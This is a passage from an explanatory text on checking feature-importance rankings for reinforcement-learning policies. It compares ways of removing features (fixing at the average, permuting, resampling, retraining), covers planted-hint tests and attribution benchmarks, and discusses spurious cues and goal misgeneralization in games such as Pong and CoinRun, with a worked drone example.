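To find out whether the task itself needs every feature, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new Hopper agents from scratch, each with one feature set to zero throughout. Most reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original, except the agents without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular velocity. So the original agent depended on features that another agent could largely do without. None of the new agents matched the original, but it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the missing feature rather than luck in training.

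When the agent could lose any one of several features with little harm, it often failed completely without all of them. Redundancy is a likely reason, since an agent with duplicate sensors may cope without either one but not without both.

Testing features one at a time therefore cannot justify removing a whole list of low-ranked features. The Ant has 351 pairs of features, so testing every pair for 100 episodes would take 35,100 episodes, and larger groups would still go untested. It is more practical to test groups of features that carry similar information, such as all the readings from one leg, and then the exact set planned for removal.

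### Four ways to remove a feature

Engelhardt and colleagues fixed features at their averages. Three other procedures are possible, and they can give different results for the same policy:

| Procedure | A drop in return shows that | No drop shows that |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the feature at its average | This policy fails when the input is stuck at that value | The policy copes with that value in the tested conditions |
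| Permute it, using recorded values from other moments | This policy needs the value to match the current situation | A mismatched value does little harm |
| Resample a plausible value, given the other features | The feature carries useful information that the others lack | The other features supply enough of the same information |
| Retrain without the feature | The new training run did worse without it | An agent can learn the task without it |

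The earlier agent whose two sensors always agree shows how far the procedures can diverge. When both sensors read +1, the correct action is −2. Removing sensor 1 then gives these actions:

| Policy | Fixed at its average | Permuted | Plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2x_1$ | 0 | −2 or +2 | −2 |
| $-x_1 - x_2$ | −1 | −2 or 0 | −2 |
| $10x_1 - 12x_2$ | −12 | −2 or −22 | −2 |

Resampling sensor 1 never changes the action, because sensor 2's reading determines sensor 1's. An agent retrained without sensor 1 could use sensor 2 instead and still output −2. Both procedures would correctly show that sensor 1 is unnecessary, but not how the existing policy reacts if that sensor sticks.

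Fixing a feature at its average is simple, but the average may be a value that never occurs, such as half a payload. It can also be a normal reading that misleads the policy, as when a height error fixed at zero always indicates that the drone is at its target height. Beechey and colleagues argue that changes in a policy's behaviour have no clear interpretation when its input is an impossible state. That objection is fair if one wants to know what the policy does in normal operation. But a broken sensor produces impossible inputs too, so to study faults one should fix the feature at the value where the real sensor would stick.

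**Permuting** preserves the feature's usual range of values but breaks its link with everything else. If the replacement is redrawn at every time step, a joint angle that normally changes smoothly jumps rapidly, and the robot may fall because of the jumps rather than the lost information. Replaying the feature's readings from another episode keeps them smooth, but they may still conflict with the other features. For example, the angle may rise while its velocity is negative.

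**Resampling plausible values** avoids such conflicts, but it requires training a model to predict the feature from the others. Once the agent starts to make mistakes, it may enter states unlike any in that model's training data, where the values it generates are no longer plausible.

**Retraining** without a feature avoids unfamiliar inputs, because the new agent has never had that feature. But the new policy may compensate for the loss in ways the original never did. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, used retraining to test a feature ranking for a simulated four-legged robot. They averaged integrated gradients over time for 64 inputs, grouped into nine types. Joint positions, body orientation, and the body's linear and angular velocity made up about 80% of the total importance. The same four types were key on flat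 and rough ground and at different gait frequencies.

New agents trained on only these four types performed about as well as agents with all nine. They also learned to pace and gallop, two gaits not used in the ranking. Performance or the rate of successful training dropped considerably if any key types were missing. This is good evidence that the ranking can help choose sensors, but it does not show that the original agents ignored the other five types. Joint positions largely determine foot positions, for example, so an agent could use either.

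Retraining and disturbing a trained agent can even give opposite rankings. *Multi-log grasping using reinforcement learning and virtual visual servoing* (2023) tested a simulated forestry crane that picks up logs using two camera images, one greyscale and one showing depth. In the retraining test, agents passed through lessons of increasing difficulty and could repeat the last one. The averages over five training runs were:

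| Inputs | Lessons passed |
|---|---|
| Original set | 91.2 |
| Without greyscale camera | 47.0 |
| Without depth camera | 10.4 |
| With joint angles added | 10.4 |

Judging by the retrained agents, the depth camera matters more. But when the researchers added noise to the finished agent's inputs, noise in the greyscale image reduced its reward more. They suggest that depth may be more important for getting through the lessons, while the finished agent depends more on the greyscale image.

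In the last row of the table, adding joint angles reduced performance as much as removing the depth camera, although the agent lost no information. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the original inputs, and they acknowledge that this favours the original agent. A drop in performance after retraining may therefore only mean that the settings do not suit the changed inputs.

Another approach is to train the agent with randomly hidden features from the beginning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly treats a removal test on a language model as valid only if training covered the altered inputs. A control policy trained with hidden features would be tested on familiar inputs. But it would probably also learn to cope with missing features, so the results would not apply to a policy trained normally.

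### Measuring the action as well as the return

A removal test that records only the return can give puzzling results, because a large change in the action may not reduce the return at all, while a small one may reduce it a lot. Measuring the change in the action too shows whether a puzzling result comes from the policy or from what happens after the action.

The calculation needs only recorded states:

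$$\text{action change}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|f(s_n) - f(s_n \text{ with feature } i \text{ replaced})\bigr|$$

For a linear policy, replacing a feature with its average removes $w_i(s_i - \mu_i)$ from the action, which is the feature's Shapley value when the visited states are the reference. The average size of the action change therefore equals the feature's absolute mean attribution. If ranking features by this value still fails to predict the effect on return, the reason must be what happens after the action.

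In nonlinear policies, a feature's absolute mean can differ from the effect of removing it. The car that steers by $x \cdot m$, where $m$ is +1 when driving forwards and −1 when reversing, has an absolute mean of 0.5 for each feature. Fixing either feature at its average of zero makes the action zero, which is a change of 1 in every state. The Shapley value is smaller because it divides the interaction's effect between the two features.

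Engelhardt and colleagues measured only return, but this calculation could help decide between their two explanations. If the action changes follow the ranking but the losses in return do not, the instability of the task is the likely cause. If the action changes don't follow the ranking either, interactions are more likely.

The forestry-crane study measured actions. It added noise to the recorded inputs and found that the greyscale image affected the grapple's positioning, its alignment and when it closed, while the depth image mostly affected when it closed. The return could not have shown these separate effects. Bezold and colleagues also recorded the action instead of the return when they swept the inputs to their compressor controller.

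Recorded states show only the immediate effect of removing a feature. To see the later effects, one can run the blinded agent and, at every step, compute the action the original policy would have taken with the true observation. If the two actions differ slightly at first and the robot then drifts into unfamiliar states, the later differences are consequences of the first mistakes. Starting the blinded and original agents from the same initial states makes the comparison more precise.

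### Planted features

A removal test can also mislead, so it helps to try explanation methods on agents whose reliance on a feature is known. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, built such agents for three Atari games. They added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen to show a strong expert agent's most probable action, and trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. A control group got random hints, so it could learn only from the game itself.

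Both groups of agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The researchers' explanation method, which blurs small parts of the image and measures how much the policy's output changes, highlighted the hint pixels for the first group but not for the second. In a survey of 31 students, 48% judged the hint-following agent more robust after watching ordinary videos. That fell to 26% with the highlighted videos.

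The planted hint was easy for the method to find because it occupied its own part of the screen and contained nearly everything the agent needed. The test does not show how well the method separates features that carry overlapping information. For a policy with numerical inputs, one could plant a hint that is correct in only 70% of the training states, so that the agent also has to use the ordinary features. The drop in performance when the hint is randomized after training would show how much the agent depends on it, and a larger drop should come with a higher importance score.

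An agent that completely ignores a feature is harder to build because, as Beechey and colleagues note, trained networks tend to use every available input to some degree. The control agents may therefore have responded slightly to their random hints. Making a feature truly irrelevant would require setting its outgoing weights in the first layer to zero.

In another test, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls, varying the rewards to change which ball was valuable. The agents' attention scores were higher for one ball than for the other. In 100 trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both, the agents mostly went for the ball with the higher score. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. This test gives a clearer result than removing a ball, because the agent can act on either ball and the screen looks normal.

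### Benchmarks of explanation methods

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test of an explanation, in which removing the features marked as critical should hurt performance and removing the others should not. Sarpong and Commey call the corresponding measures for model outputs comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They also describe a weaker test that checks only whether the attributions add up to the right total. Exact Shapley values always pass this weaker test, so passing it is not evidence that the ranking is useful.

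Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared seven methods on four tasks with numerical inputs. They used two kinds of change: setting features to zero, and adding a little random noise. Both tests measure the policy's output in recorded states, not the return. For Cart Pole, two of the methods scored as follows:

| Test | TabularSHAP | GradientSHAP | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement after zeroing important features | 0.134 | 0.268 | Lower |
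| Agreement after zeroing unimportant features | 0.960 | 0.827 | Higher |
| Output change from noise in important features | 0.452 | 0.655 | Higher |
| Output change from noise in unimportant features | 0.522 | 0.312 | Lower |

TabularSHAP wins both zeroing tests but loses both noise tests, where noise in the features it ranked as unimportant had a larger effect than noise in the important ones. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that random noise introduces. A simpler explanation is that zeroing changes a feature a lot and noise changes it only a little, and a policy can respond strongly to one and weakly to the other. TabularSHAP may also miss details of how the network responds to small changes, because it explains a set of decision trees trained to imitate the policy.

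Another weakness of the benchmark is relevant to the choice between absolute and signed means. Some methods give negative scores, and it is not obvious whether a feature with a large negative score should count as important. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features in each state by both absolute and signed score, and kept whichever result was better, so readers can't tell from the published numbers which ranking works better. This also gave methods with signed scores two chances to do well, while methods with only positive scores had one.

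Xiong and colleagues also describe a practical success. Computer-controlled fighters in an online game kept attacking twice before a special move that should have followed the first attack. TabularSHAP attributed this mainly to a flag marking the move as unavailable. Engineers traced the flag to a bug in detecting that a fighter was standing on the ground after an attack. Once they fixed it, the fighters learned the correct sequence. This result supports the explanation in this case, but one selected success does not establish how often the method is right.

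Newer benchmarks are designed to give more reliable answers. The one in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) has three policies for a survival game, trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation and predicts what the policy will do in a new state. The benchmark treats SHAP as useful but possibly noisy evidence, and the policy's observed decisions in edited states as reliable evidence. The rewards show what each policy was trained to do, but not which inputs its network uses.

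*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari game console so that gradients can pass through it. The rebuilt console matches the original exactly on all 64 supported games. Researchers can compare an attribution with the console's known workings, such as the path from joystick to screen. So far the test is a qualitative study of gradients. It provides known answers only about the console, and a trained agent's network would still be a black box.

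### Cues that coincide with the goal

If a cue always appears with the thing that earns the reward during training, an agent can follow either one and get the same return. Removing one may not show which one the agent follows, but putting them in conflict can.

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent constantly follows the ball, so its paddle reveals the ball's approximate height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents had learned to use the opponent's paddle. The agents scored well and maps of important pixels looked sensible, but a standard agent could no longer catch the ball when the opponent was invisible. In agents with readable inputs, such as the distance between two objects, removing the inputs that involved the opponent's paddle corrected the problem.

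An agent might play badly against an invisible opponent simply because the screen is unfamiliar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder change, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Its paddle is still in an ordinary position, but that position no longer matches the ball's. The paper also explains that importance maps had not exposed the problem because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player, without showing how the agent combines them.

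Blüml and colleagues tested about 130 people on 15 games and one variation of each to rule out that the altered games are simply harder. People improved in 13 of the 15 variations. The agents usually got worse, and even the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents lost more than half its performance in 10. The agents therefore probably relied on details that people don't need, but a drop in one altered game is not enough by itself to identify the detail.

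CoinRun is a platform game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behavior.

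The return alone can make such a failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

An agent may earn a low return after the cue has moved because it plays badly in unfamiliar levels, rather than because it follows the other cue. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes these explanations by testing agents on levels where the intended and unintended goals coincide, and by scoring them on the unintended goal in levels where the goals differ. An agent that does well on both tests is capable but is following the wrong cue.

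Conflicts can also separate two properties of one object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape. Removing the yellow line would not have revealed this, because its colour and shape would have disappeared together.

Beylier and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut in a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons. The buttons never moved, so the agent could reach them by sensing its own joints, without looking. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm gave significantly more attention to the buttons, but also performed much worse. This result supports the suspicion only indirectly, because it compares differently trained agents. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would test the shortcut directly.

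### Checking two features of the drone

For the hovering drone, with thrust $-2x + 0.5u - 4h$, the height error $x$ ranks first and the obstacle flag $h$ ranks last. Suppose that episodes last 200 steps and that one in five includes an obstacle that stays overhead for ten steps. Suppose also that a drone without the flag would crash in half of those encounters and lose 100 points each time.

1. **Measure the action on recorded states.** Because the policy is linear, the average changes equal the absolute means, 2 for the height error and 0.08 for the flag. The flag's small average hides a change of 3.96 in the states with an obstacle, so the largest changes need reporting too.
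2. **Run the blinded drones.** Without the height error, the drone no longer corrects its height and should soon drift away, so a few episodes are enough. Without the flag, it crashes in 10% of episodes. There is a 35% chance that ten episodes include no crash. Over 100 episodes the average loss is 10 points, with a standard error of 3, so the effect would usually be visible.
3. **Create a conflict.** Turning the flag on when nothing is overhead should lower the thrust by 4. If it does, the drone responds to the flag itself and not just to something else that usually accompanies obstacles.
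4. **Retrain without each feature.** With only payload and the obstacle flag left, a new drone has no way to measure its height and should fail. A new drone without the flag might learn to fly low all the time and avoid most crashes. That would make the flag unnecessary for a redesigned drone, but the existing one would still crash without it.
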